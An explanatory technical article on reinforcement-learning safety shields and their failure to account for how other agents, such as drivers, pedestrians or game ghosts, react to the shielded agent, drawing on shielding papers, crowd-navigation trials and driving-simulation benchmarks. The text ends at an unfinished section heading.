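# Safety shields that ignore how other agents react to the shielded agent

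## What is a safety shield, and what does it assume about other agents?

A safety shield is a component that sits between a decision-making agent and its environment and blocks dangerous actions. Most work on shields is in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually comes to favour the actions that earned more. It finds out that an action is disastrous only by taking it, which is a much more serious problem for a car or a warehouse robot than in a video game. A shield is meant to let the agent keep learning without causing these disasters.

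To judge which actions are dangerous, a shield needs a model of what happens next, which often depends on other agents. The *ego agent*, a term from driving research, is the agent that carries the shield. The *other agents* are all those in the scene whose actions the ego agent does not control, such as pedestrians, drivers, other robots or opponents in a game. A *reaction* is any dependence of their behaviour on the ego agent's position, actions or general way of behaving. For example, a driver who sees a car nosing into her lane may brake or close the gap. Designers usually write down or learn the model of the other agents before the ego agent is deployed, so the model can easily miss how they will react to that agent.

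### Policies, decision processes and shields

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a transition function $P(s,a,s')$, which gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation.

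This definition allows only one decision-maker, so whatever the other agents do has to go into $P$, along with the wind and the slippery floor. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), an overview by several of the people who developed the method, describes the transition function this way.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put a shield in this loop. In preemptive shielding, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions at every step, and the agent picks from the list. In post-posed shielding, the agent picks any action, and the shield replaces it if it is unsafe. Post-posed shielding works with almost any agent, including one that has finished training and has no information about the shield. However, when the shield replaces an action, a learning agent may wrongly credit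 the result to the action it proposed. Preemptive shielding avoids this problem but needs a learning algorithm that can accept a list of forbidden actions.

Alshiekh and colleagues computed the safe actions by solving a game between the agent and its environment. The designer supplies a safety rule and an *abstraction*, a coarse, non-probabilistic model of which observations can follow which actions. The environment may choose any observation that the abstraction permits, and the agent must keep the safety rule satisfied forever. An action is safe if the agent can still do this after taking it, whatever the environment does. One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank whose valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and must hold each setting for at least three seconds. The shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because the tank might overflow before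 the valve could close again.

The shield's guarantee covers only environments that match the abstraction, so the construction counts the game as won by the agent if the real environment does something the abstraction rules out. One of the test worlds contained another agent, which circled the middle of a grid, and there the shield had an exact model of the environment.

### The Pac-Man shield

Absolute safety is often impossible to guarantee. A delivery drone cannot rule out a collision with an aircraft that flies erratically, and a shield that blocked every action with any conceivable risk would keep the drone on the ground. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) therefore builds a shield that works with probabilities and tests it on Pac-Man, the arcade game in which a player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase him. Pac-Man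 is the ego agent, and the paper calls the ghosts "adversaries", a word it also uses for forklifts that are simply in the way.

The construction begins with watching the ghosts, one at a time, in small mazes. For a ghost at place $v$, the researchers divided the maze into zones as seen from the ghost: near or far, north or south, east or west. They then counted how often the ghost took each corridor out of $v$ while Pac-Man stood in zone $c$. Dividing each count by the total gives the ghost's behaviour model:

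$$B(v,c)(v \to v') = \frac{n(v \to v',\,c)}{\sum_{w} n(v \to w,\,c)}$$

Here $n$ is the count. If a ghost at some junction turned north 30 of the 40 times that Pac-Man was nearby to the north, $B$ gives that turn a probability of 0.75.

The next step is to build a Markov decision process from the maze and the ghost models. Each state records the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts and whose turn it is. Pac-Man chooses a corridor on his turn, and each ghost moves at random on its turn with probabilities from $B$. The model leaves out the dots because they affect the score but not safety. This reduces one maze from roughly $10^{50}$ states to $10^{12}$.

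The next step is model checking, a family of algorithms that calculate the probability of an event in such a model without estimating it from simulated games. For each action open to Pac-Man, the model checker computes the action's risk, which is the probability that a ghost catches him within ten steps if he plays as safely as possible after that action. Jansen and colleagues stopped at ten steps because the probability of capture over an unlimited future is often one, whatever Pac-Man does, and because errors in a learned ghost model accumulate the further ahead one calculates.

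Last, the shield compares the risks. With a strictness setting $\delta$ between 0 and 1, an action $a$ stays allowed if

$$\delta \cdot \text{risk}(a) \le \min_{a'} \text{risk}(a').$$

Suppose the three available corridors carry risks of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20, and $\delta$ is 0.5. The shield allows the second corridor because half of its risk is below 0.02, and blocks the third because half of its risk is 0.10. At $\delta = 1$ it allows only the safest actions, and at $\delta = 0$ it allows all of them. Because the rule compares each action with the safest one, how much it blocks depends a lot on the situation. If some action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that has any. If Pac-Man's safest action has a risk of 0.5, then at $\delta = 0.5$ the shield blocks nothing. In the experiments, the shield also temporarily lowered $\delta$ whenever Pac-Man stopped making progress.

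Jansen and colleagues compared a simple learning agent with and without the shield over 300 training episodes. Pac-Man earned 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze. He lost 500 when a ghost caught him and 1 for every step.

| Maze | Ghosts | Win rate, no shield | Win rate, shield | Average score, no shield | Average score, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.84 | −359.6 | 535.3 |
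| 17×6 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.40 | −195.6 | 253.9 |
| 17×10 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.07 | −220.8 | −40.5 |
| 27×25 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −129.3 | 339.9 |

These results are from 2020, use a very basic learner, and cover only the training phase. With one ghost, the shield has a very large effect. With four ghosts in the largest maze, Pac-Man never won a game with or without the shield, though it scored far more points with the shield before losing. The researchers attribute the losses to the ten-step horizon, which is too short to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded.

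I suspect a shortcut in the computation also played a part. To save time, the method calculates the risk from each ghost separately and then combines the numbers. If Pac-Man is in a corridor with a ghost approaching from each end, he could escape either ghost alone by running the other way. Both separate risks, and therefore the combined risk, may be zero even though the true risk is close to one.

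### What the ghost model contains

The ghosts in this model do react to Pac-Man, so the shield does not ignore reactions entirely. If he moves from far in the south to near in the north, the zone $c$ changes, and so do the probabilities of the ghosts' moves.

What $B$ has no place for is Pac-Man's policy. A ghost with Pac-Man close by to the north turns north with the same probability whether Pac-Man is a reckless beginner, a cautious player behind a shield, or somebody who has used the same escape route fifty times running. Written out, with $\pi$ for Pac-Man's policy, the model contains $P(\text{ghost move} \mid v, c)$ and the shield relies on

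$$P(\text{ghost move} \mid v, c, \pi) = P(\text{ghost move} \mid v, c) \quad \text{for every } \pi.$$

Other agents' behavior can depend on the ego agent in several ways, including through its policy, and some of these weaken a safety guarantee more than others.

In Pac-Man, the assumption is nearly harmless. The game came from Berkeley teaching software whose ghosts are short, fixed programs that never learn anything about the player, so the experiment didn't test the assumption. But Jansen and colleagues also describe a self-driving taxi that has to keep its probability of colliding with other cars below 0.5%. Human drivers form opinions about the car in front of them, so the equation above is a much stronger assumption for the taxi.

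Jansen and colleagues write that the validity of their results depends only on the quality of the model. Five years later, Könighofer and colleagues write that a shield's guarantees are "always relative to the world model". I read both statements as conditions on the guarantees, not as reassurance. Model checking gives exact results for the decision process it is given, but whether the ghosts in that process behave like real ghosts is a separate, empirical question.

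A worst-case shield, by contrast, ignores $B$ and allows for every move that the other agents could physically make. It doesn't need to predict their reactions, because any reaction is already among those moves, but it blocks many actions that would have turned out fine.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, provide software that builds either kind. In one test, an agent had to cross a grid to a goal while avoiding an adversary, and the shield assumed that the adversary might always make the most harmful move available. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and avoided the adversary, while captures of the unshielded agent kept rising throughout training. Because the adversary followed a fixed patrol route, the test shows that an agent can still reach its goal under worst-case caution in a small grid, but it provides little evidence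 about opponents that react to the agent.

### Control barrier functions

In robotics, where positions and speeds vary continuously, engineers speak of safety filters, which Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, describe as the counterpart of shields. A common form is the control barrier function. This is a function $h$ of the state that is positive where the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger, for instance the distance to a pedestrian minus one metre. The filter demands that

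$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The closer the robot gets, the more slowly it may approach, and $h$ never drops below zero. When the robot's controller proposes a command that breaks this condition, the filter substitutes the nearest command that satisfies it, which is post-posed shielding under another name. With a walking pedestrian, $\dot h$ depends on the pedestrian's velocity as well as the robot's, and the filter has to get that velocity from somewhere. If it uses a forecast that stays the same whatever the robot does (say, that the pedestrian will keep walking at the present speed), it relies on an *exogenous prediction*. That is a stronger assumption than the one in the Pac-Man shield, where the ghosts at least respond to position.

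### What delta-shields guarantee

Even with a perfect model of the other agents, a shield of the Pac-Man type, which the literature calls a $\delta$-shield, does not guarantee that the total risk stays below some limit. Jansen and colleagues warned in 2020 that a run of bad choices could still lead to a violation with high probability, and Heck and colleagues have now worked out how bad the problem is.

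Their simplest example has two decisions. At each one, the agent can take a safe action or a risky one that ends in disaster 10% of the time. After both decisions, it faces an unavoidable 10% risk of disaster. An agent that plays safe twice has a total risk of 0.10. One risky action raises it to 0.19, and two raise it to 0.271. With a limit of 0.2 and $\delta = 0.5$, the shield allows the risky action at the first decision. That action has a risk of 0.19, assuming the agent plays safe afterwards, and half of that is 0.095, which is below the safe action's risk of 0.10. The calculation is the same at the second decision because it ignores the risk already taken. The shield therefore allows the risky action again, and the agent's total risk is 0.271, above the limit.

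A fixed cap on each action's risk does not help, because the risk of the whole run can be higher than the cap. Pranger and Könighofer's software allows any action whose own risk is below a chosen threshold, so with a threshold of 0.2 it would allow both risky actions.

Heck and colleagues prove that, in general, no shield can keep the total risk within a limit without sometimes interfering with an agent that was already safe. Suppose a coin flip sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and a fatal one, and the limit on the probability of death is 0.5. An agent that would choose the fatal action in only one room dies with probability 0.5, which is within the limit, while an agent that would choose it in both rooms is certain to die. The shield observes only the room the agent is in, so it cannot tell these agents apart, and it must either let the second exceed the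 limit or interfere with the first.

Heck and colleagues offer shields that allow the agent less freedom but guarantee that its probability of reaching a bad state stays within a set limit. One of them starts from the strictest possible shield and records what the agent tries to do. Between episodes, it adds a recorded choice to the allowed set if even the worst policy that the enlarged set permits would stay under the limit. Adding choices during an episode breaks the guarantee. They tested this shield on a power-management problem with an agent that ignored safety and, without a shield, reached a bad state with probability 0.479. For limits of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2, the shield reduced this to about 0.010, 0.047 and 0.062. A variant of the $\delta$-shield that adds a margin to the lowest risk instead of scaling it left the probability at 0.479 for all three limits. The original $\delta$-shield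 stayed within the limits in these tests, but only because a risk-free action was always available, so it blocked every risky one.

All of these proofs start from a known decision process. Heck and colleagues assume full knowledge of it. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court et al., 2025), which gives a strict guarantee during both training and testing, assumes that the part relevant to safety is known. Other researchers learn the process from logged data and put confidence bounds around it, as in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose rule for allowing an action also ignores past risk. For Pac-Man, knowing the process would mean having the right $B$ for the policy he follows once the shield is on.

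## When does a reaction break a shield's guarantee?

A reaction breaks a guarantee by making the real transition probabilities differ from those in the shield's model. Whether a better model can remove the difference depends on what the other agents respond to. Let $x$ be the ego agent's position, $y$ the positions of the other agents, $a$ the ego agent's current action and $\pi$ its policy. The table gives the probability that the other agents move to positions $y'$ in four cases.

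| What the other agents respond to | Probability of their next move | Does one fixed transition function fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the ego agent | $P(y' \mid y)$ | Yes |
| Its position and current action, by a fixed rule | $P(y' \mid x, y, a)$ | Yes |
| Its policy, because they know or expect it | $P(y' \mid x, y, a, \pi)$ | No, each policy has its own |
| Its past policies, from which they learn | $P(y' \mid x, y, a, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_{k-1})$ in the $k$-th deployment | No, it changes between deployments |

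### Which reactions fit in a Markov decision process?

A warehouse robot that runs a fixed loop without sensors does not react to the ego agent. A driver who always brakes when a car noses into her lane does react, but by a fixed rule, as the Pac-Man ghosts do. A Markov decision process with a fixed transition function can represent both exactly. The function takes the ego agent's action as an input, so it can give the driver very different probabilities when a car noses in than when it holds back. If the designer uses an exogenous prediction, $P(y' \mid y)$, for a driver who follows $P(y' \mid x, y, a)$, the shield's predictions of her behavior will be wrong, but the designer can fix the model by adding $x$ and $a$ as inputs.

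That repair no longer works once drivers respond to the policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical experiment in which an autonomous car picks a careful or an aggressive driving style at random each morning. Other drivers don't know today's style, so they treat the car the same on both kinds of day, and careful driving presumably comes out ahead. If a manufacturer then sells thousands of these cars, all careful, drivers learn that the cars rarely take risks, and they cut in front of them more often. Journeys take longer than the experiment suggested, and some of the safety benefit disappears, because the experiment only measured careful driving when other drivers didn't know the car would be careful.

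Bell and colleagues handle this by making the policy an input to the transition function, $T(s,a,\pi)$. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) similarly gives each policy its own transition function $P_\pi$, and also uses autonomous cars as an example. Neither framework requires the other agents to be rational. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which $P_\pi$ is the same for every policy (*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

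For any single policy, $P_\pi$ is an ordinary transition function, and a designer who knew it could build a correct shield for that policy. But switching the shield on, tightening its limit or adding a rule changes the ego agent's policy, which can change the transition function the shield needs.

Bell and colleagues also give a numerical version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor rewards people according to the choice he expects of them. If an agent takes action A with probability $q$ and action B otherwise, the average reward is $10q$ for A and $10q + 5$ for B. B is better by 5 at any given $q$, but an agent that always takes A earns 10 and one that always takes B earns 5. They describe this as a simple model of the driving case, with B as a manoeuvre that lets other drivers cut the car off at no risk. A learner that compares actions at its current policy will drift towards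 B, because the comparison leaves out how the rewards change with the policy.

When drivers learn from experience, their reactions also change over time. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) models users who adapt gradually to changes in an online platform, so each round's environment depends on both the current policy and the previous environment. Markov decision processes assume that transition probabilities stay the same over time, which is why *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) calls them adequate for single-agent environments.

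A designer can sometimes recover a fixed transition function by adding the other agents' memory to the state. If drivers respond only to what they have seen the car do, positions and memories together determine the transition probabilities. But the car cannot observe what drivers remember, and those memories carry over from one trip to the next.

### How wrong can the calculated risk be?

The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. If the only outcomes are a crash and no crash, and a model gives a crash a probability of 0.02 when the true probability is 0.20, the distance is 0.18.

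Suppose that the modelled and true distributions of the next state are at most $e$ apart, for every state and action. Then, for any policy, the modelled and true probabilities of a safety violation within $H$ steps differ by at most

$$1-(1-e)^H.$$

With $e = 0.02$ and $H = 10$, the horizon of the Pac-Man shield, this is about 0.18. The true risk could therefore be 0.21 when the shield calculates 0.03.

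The proof uses a *coupling*, which runs the model and the real world side by side from the same starting state with the same policy. Two distributions at distance $e$ have at least $1-e$ of their probability in common, so we can draw the two next states jointly and make them identical with probability at least $1-e$, while each still follows its own distribution. As long as the two runs agree, the same argument applies to the next step, so they agree for all $H$ steps with probability at least $(1-e)^H$. Runs that agree throughout either both contain a violation or both avoid one. The two risks can therefore differ by at most the probability that the runs separate, which is at most $1-(1-e)^H$.

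Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove the bound for Markov chains, which is what a decision process becomes once the policy is fixed. Their proof matches the transitions of the two processes piece by piece, and the result covers any event determined by the first $H$ steps. They note that it extends to decision processes if the condition holds for every choice of action. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, obtain the same formula by tracking how much two distributions overlap. Each step preserves at least a fraction $1-e$ of the previous overlap, which they write as $1-\epsilon/2$ because their distance is twice as large. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) uses coupling to compare two policies in one world instead of one policy in two worlds.

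Many papers use the simpler bound $He$, which is close to the exact one when errors are small. But with $e = 0.1$ and $H = 10$, it equals 1 and is useless, while the exact bound is 0.65. Lobel and Parr explain that the usual linear argument adds another $e$ of misplaced probability at every step, so the total can exceed 1.

No smaller bound holds in general. Bian and Abate prove this with an example in which one process never reaches a bad state and the other moves to one with probability $e$ at every step. Over $H$ steps, the two risks are exactly 0 and $1-(1-e)^H$. A driver who very occasionally does something the model rules out would produce this pattern.

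In most situations the bound is pessimistic because it counts harmless errors in full. If a model predicts that a pedestrian will turn left and he turns right, the error may be large even though both paths lead away from the car. The bound also doesn't give the direction of the error. If real drivers yield more than the model predicts, the true risk is lower than the calculated risk, so the guarantee holds and the shield is too cautious. The guarantee fails only when the model understates the risk by enough that the true risk exceeds the limit.

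### What shields with learned models require

Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, shield agents in Atari video games with a learned model instead of a given one. Their theorem requires a per-step error of at most $\epsilon/n$ at every state to estimate the probability of staying safe for $n$ steps to within $\epsilon$. For an accuracy of 0.05 over ten steps, the limit is 0.005. They call this assumption "quite strong" and suggest that it may only be necessary in states that matter for safety. *RECREG* (2026), a more recent shield that can fall back on a recovery policy, has a condition of the same form.

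*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) re-estimates the model in rounds from the shielded agent's own experience and tracks the estimate's error. It plots the average error over states and actions, but the bound above needs the largest error. A low average could hide one badly modelled junction. The test environments also have a single true transition function, so the estimate has a fixed target to approach.

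If other agents respond to the policy, the error is no longer a property of the model alone. The bound still holds for each policy, but with

$$e(\pi) = \max_{s,a}\, d_{TV}\big(\hat P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P_\pi(\cdot \mid s,a)\big),$$

where $\hat P$ is the model and $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance. An engineer who measures $e$ under last year's policy has no figure for this year's. Mandal and colleagues need some control over this for their own proofs, so they assume that the transition function changes by at most a constant times the change in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. With such a constant, a designer could turn a planned change of policy into an allowance for extra error. But somebody would first have to measure it for the drivers in question.

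Some shields tolerate reactions better because they assume less about the environment. Like the water-tank shield, the shields in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) need a model that allows every transition that can really happen, but the model doesn't have to be right about how often each one happens. If drivers react by cutting in ten times as often, the guarantee still holds as long as the model already allowed for cutting in. It fails if a reaction produces something the model excluded, for example if the model assumes that everybody obeys the speed limit and an impatient driver breaks it to pass a slow autonomous car.

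In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) replace each transition probability distribution with a set of distributions and imagine an adversary who picks from the set, possibly choosing differently after each history. Their shield keeps the probability of a violation under the limit whatever the adversary picks. This covers any reaction that stays inside the sets, including reactions to the ego agent's policy or its past behaviour. However, they estimate the sets from samples, and with high confidence the sets contain the true probabilities of the process that generated those samples. If the other agents then change their behaviour in response to a new policy, the true probabilities can move outside the sets. More data from the old policy makes this easier because it narrows the sets.

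### A junction where the shield is first unsafe and then frozen

The following example is invented, with a formula and numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short. Its crash risks are far higher than those on real roads.

An autonomous car arrives at a junction and can go or wait. Waiting is always safe. Other drivers have a general idea of how often cars of this type go, and they give way accordingly. If such cars go a fraction $g$ of the time, the probability of a crash when one goes is

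$$0.5\,(1-g).$$

When the cars always go, other drivers give way and nobody crashes, but when they almost never go, a car that suddenly goes has a 50% chance of crashing. Drivers respond to the policy, so the risk depends on what such cars usually do, which can't be determined from this car's position or current action.

The company collects data while its cars go 96% of the time, and finds a crash risk of $0.5 \times 0.04 = 0.02$. Its shield blocks any action with a risk above 0.05, so it allows the cars to go. (A $\delta$-shield of the Pac-Man type would have blocked going from the start, since waiting has no risk.) The company then adds a second safety rule, which makes the cars wait whenever visibility is poor. This lowers $g$ to 0.6. Other drivers don't know about the rule and notice only that these cars often hesitate, so they give way less often in all weather. The table shows the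 results.

| Stage | $g$ | Shield's estimate of the risk of going | True risk of going | Shield's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Allow |
| New rule for poor visibility | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.20 | Allow |
| Company re-estimates the risk | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Forbid |
| Ban in force | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Forbid |

In the second row, the shield allows an action with four times the permitted risk. The cars now go less often, but the share of junction visits that end in a crash still rises from about 0.02 ($0.96 \times 0.02$) to 0.12 ($0.6 \times 0.20$). The per-step error is 0.18. If a car goes at ten such junctions, the probability of at least one crash is 0.18 under the model, but the true probability is 0.89. The gap of 0.71 is within the bound of 0.86 for this error.

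New data then correct the estimate to 0.20, and the shield, working as designed, forbids going, so $g$ falls to 0. With no cars going, the company gets no new data on what happens when they do, and the estimate stays at 0.20 even though the true risk of going is now 0.50. A correct estimate would also lead to a ban, because any single car that went would face that risk. Yet if the cars went at least 90% of the time, the risk of going would be 0.05 or less, within the company's limit. The shield cannot detect this because its model assigns a risk to each act of going, not to a policy of usually going.

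Omitting one variable, $g$, therefore makes the same shield first unsafe and then frozen. In the frozen state its guarantee holds, because the model is exact for cars that always wait. The accuracy checks don't reveal a problem either. For instance, Goodall and Belardinelli's condition on the amount of data covers only actions that the policy takes with non-negligible probability. Getting out of the frozen state may also be dangerous. If drivers would respond to an announcement, the company could announce that its cars will start going again. If drivers respond only to experience, the cars would have to go at a risk above the limit until drivers had learned to expect it.

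Researchers who study lending, bail and hiring call this lack of data *selective labels*. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, defines it as the absence of observed outcomes under one of the possible decisions. For example, a judge who refuses bail never learns whether the defendant would have reoffended if released. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the case where the deployed model both changes how people behave and determines whose outcomes are observed. It shows that one round of retraining on only accepted cases can produce a model as far from the one that complete data would give as the model class allows.

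Robust shields do not fully solve the junction problem. If the company built its set of possible crash risks from the first data, the set might run from 0.01 to 0.03, and the shield would still let the cars go when the true risk was 0.20. If the set allowed for every possible $g$, it would run from 0 to 0.5. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield restricts the probabilities of an agent's actions, so with a limit of 0.05 on the crash risk of a whole visit, it would let the cars go one time in ten, since $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. That is safe and, unlike the ban, keeps producing data. But all the data would come from cars going 10% of the time, when the risk of going is 0.45. To discover that going 90% of the time is acceptable, the company would need a model that includes $g$.

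## What happens when planners that ignore reactions meet people who react?

The frozen shield at the invented junction has a real counterpart in robotics. A robot that has to cross a busy room forecasts where each person will walk and looks for a path that stays clear of all of them. Once the room is crowded enough, it finds no such path, so it stops or makes long detours, while people walk through the same crowd without much trouble. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the *freezing robot problem* in *Unfreezing the robot*. The robot has a planner rather than a separate shield, but both reject any movement that looks too dangerous based on their forecasts.

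### Why perfect forecasts do not help

A simple way to forecast a pedestrian's position is to assume that she keeps her present velocity, with some random error. The error accumulates, so the region where she might be grows over time. Suppose the robot's estimate of her speed has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second. The standard deviation of her position is then 0.6 metres after two seconds and 3 metres after ten, when the stretch that contains her with 95% probability is about 12 metres long. If the robot must avoid that whole stretch, one person blocks the full width of a six-metre-wide room.

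Several groups tried to prevent freezing with better forecasts, by modelling in more detail how individuals walk or by keeping the uncertainty artificially small. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that this can't work in general. Suppose the robot knows everybody's future path exactly and treats those paths as fixed. It then has to fit its own path into the space left over. Each extra person can only reduce that space, so with enough people there is no free path. Uncertainty makes this worse, because the robot has to avoid a larger area around each person. Freezing can also happen in sparse crowds. If three people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, it has to go around them, even if they would have let it through.

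The forecasts in this argument are perfect only in that they describe the paths people would take if the robot had no effect on them. When the robot walks towards a group and the group opens up, the forecast is wrong, and no amount of data on how people walk without the robot would have corrected it. The error comes from using an exogenous prediction for people who react to the robot's position, and a designer can fix it by making that position an input to the forecast.

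Modeling people's reactions can also go wrong. Trautman warns that a robot would be overaggressive and potentially dangerous if its model assumed that everyone gives way to whatever path it chooses. He prefers to forecast the robot and the people together, as agents who all make room for one another.

### The cafeteria trials

Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in a Caltech cafeteria at lunchtime in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*. A wheeled robot had to travel six metres through whoever was there, usually five to thirty people. Over about three months, the team completed 488 runs out of roughly 800 attempts.

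The noncooperative planner forecast each person separately. The two cooperative planners started from similar separate forecasts but assigned low probability to any joint future in which two agents, including the robot, came close to each other. An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other, and the team counted these runs as unsafe.

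| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative, several possible destinations per person | 126 | 63% |
| Cooperative, one destination per person | 89 | 28% |
| Cooperative, several possible destinations per person | 108 | 19% |

The noncooperative planner was so cautious about people that it had trouble finding safe paths through the crowd. It tried to steer the robot along the walls instead, which led to unsafe runs because the robot's movements weren't precise enough.

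A fourth planner, designed to be safe, drove straight towards the goal, looked only half a second ahead, and slowed or stopped whenever a collision was likely. At a density of about 0.55 people per square metre it moved extremely slowly, and above that it stopped and waited for the crowd to thin out. People driving the robot remotely got through at higher densities, although they found anything above 0.8 very difficult.

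The headline comparison of 63% with 19% unsafe runs overstates the benefit of cooperation, because the noncooperative planner did more of its runs in dense crowds. The paper's plots show the number of unsafe runs in each band of crowd density, which allows a correction. If the better cooperative planner had kept its own failure rate in each band but faced the noncooperative planner's mix of crowds, about 40 of 126 runs would have been unsafe, compared with the noncooperative planner's 80. The difference is then a factor of two instead of more than three, which is still large, although some of the densest bands contain only two or three cooperative runs.

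There are other reasons to be cautious about these results. The operator stayed within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how people moved. The team was also testing its own method. Finally, an emergency stop doesn't mean there would have been a collision, because in some cases the person might have stepped aside at the last moment.

People also have to notice a robot before they can cooperate with it. The first version was nearly invisible to patrons in crowds above 0.3 people per square metre, so the team gave it a torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. *Frozone* (2020) presents a method that steers a robot away from places where pedestrians could trap it. This lowered the freezing rate in tests, but *Frozone* concludes that the method could not eliminate freezing without human cooperation.

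### What replayed traffic hides

Crowd trials are slow, and the equivalent with cars would be dangerous, so developers of automated vehicles test mostly in simulation. An easy way to fill a simulated road is to replay recorded traffic. The planner controls the ego car, and every other car repeats its recorded movements. The traffic is realistic as long as the ego car does exactly what the recorded car did. But if the ego car slows down or changes lane, the others don't react and may drive straight through it. *CausalDrive* (2026) calls this the "ghost effect".

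Testing a planner against replayed traffic can make it look worse or better than it is. A human driver would often brake for a car that merges in front of her, but a replayed driver won't, so a sensible merge can look like a crash. Human drivers might also start cutting in front of a hesitant car, but replayed drivers don't react to its hesitation, so the test misses this problem.

*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested replay on scenes from nuPlan, a dataset of more than 1,000 hours of driving, by giving the ego car a different but feasible path. In 83.46% of the 2,636 scenes, at least one replayed car collided with it. The researchers chose paths that would create a conflict if nobody reacted, so this isn't the failure rate for ordinary driving. It shows that replay usually fails in the situations where reactions matter most.

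The nuPlan simulator therefore offers a second mode, in which the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's speed from the distance to the car in front. More recent work replaces IDM with traffic models learned from recordings. The table shows three planners' scores out of 100 for a mix of safety, progress and comfort. The first two columns of scores come from *MDG* (2025), and the last two come from *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which used a harder set of scenes.

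| Planner | Replay | IDM traffic | IDM traffic, hard scenes | Learned traffic, hard scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM (rules) | 75.60 | 77.33 | 62.26 | 57.49 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.84 | 92.12 | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned from human driving) | 89.87 | 82.80 | 68.83 | 75.70 |

The learned planner loses seven points when the traffic starts to react, while the rule-based planners' scores barely change. *CaRL* (2025) attributes this kind of drop to training, because planners that imitate human driving learn in non-reactive traffic and have trouble adapting. Its own planner, which learned by trial and error in simulation, scored 91.3 in replay and 90.6 in IDM traffic.

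But when Peng and colleagues replaced IDM traffic with learned traffic, the ranking reversed. One reason may be that planners do best in traffic that drives as they do. PDM-Closed is built around IDM, so it has an advantage when every other car follows IDM. The learned traffic and the learned planners both come from recordings of human driving. A shield tested only in IDM traffic could therefore look good because its model of other drivers matches the simulator's.

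Some evidence suggests that learned traffic is closer to reality than IDM traffic. Peng and colleagues also made the ego car repeat the human driver's recorded path, and on the hard scenes it scored only 68.80 in IDM traffic and 85.85 in learned traffic. The real drives went fine, so the lower score is probably due to unrealistic IDM traffic.

Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, note that IDM cars cannot react to vehicles in adjacent lanes, so they barely test merging. They also replaced IDM with learned traffic and found that IDM had overestimated planners' performance, by amounts that varied between planners. Part of the drop may come from the scoring. According to *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026), some of the scoring rules compare the ego car with the recorded human. As traffic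 becomes more reactive, the human's recorded path becomes harder to follow, and the planner loses points even if it drives well.

A planner's performance also depends on how aggressive the other drivers are. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tests planners among cautious, normal and aggressive simulated drivers who differ in a single setting. In one set of scenes, a learned planner called SMART scored 34.86 among aggressive drivers and 21.49 among cautious ones. In another set, the gap was smaller, with scores of 47.52 and 42.79. These drivers don't change their style in response to the planner's car, but the results show how much a planner's performance could change if real drivers did.

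Reactive simulation is not always better for training, either. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026), training with reactive cars improved results by more than 23% over the first second of a simulated drive, but training with replayed cars did better between four and six seconds, especially when the planner updated its plan often. An equal mix of the two was the most reliable. A likely explanation is that simulated drivers drift away from realistic behaviour over several seconds, whereas recorded drivers stay realistic but can't react.

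### Does a more accurate forecast make a safer car?

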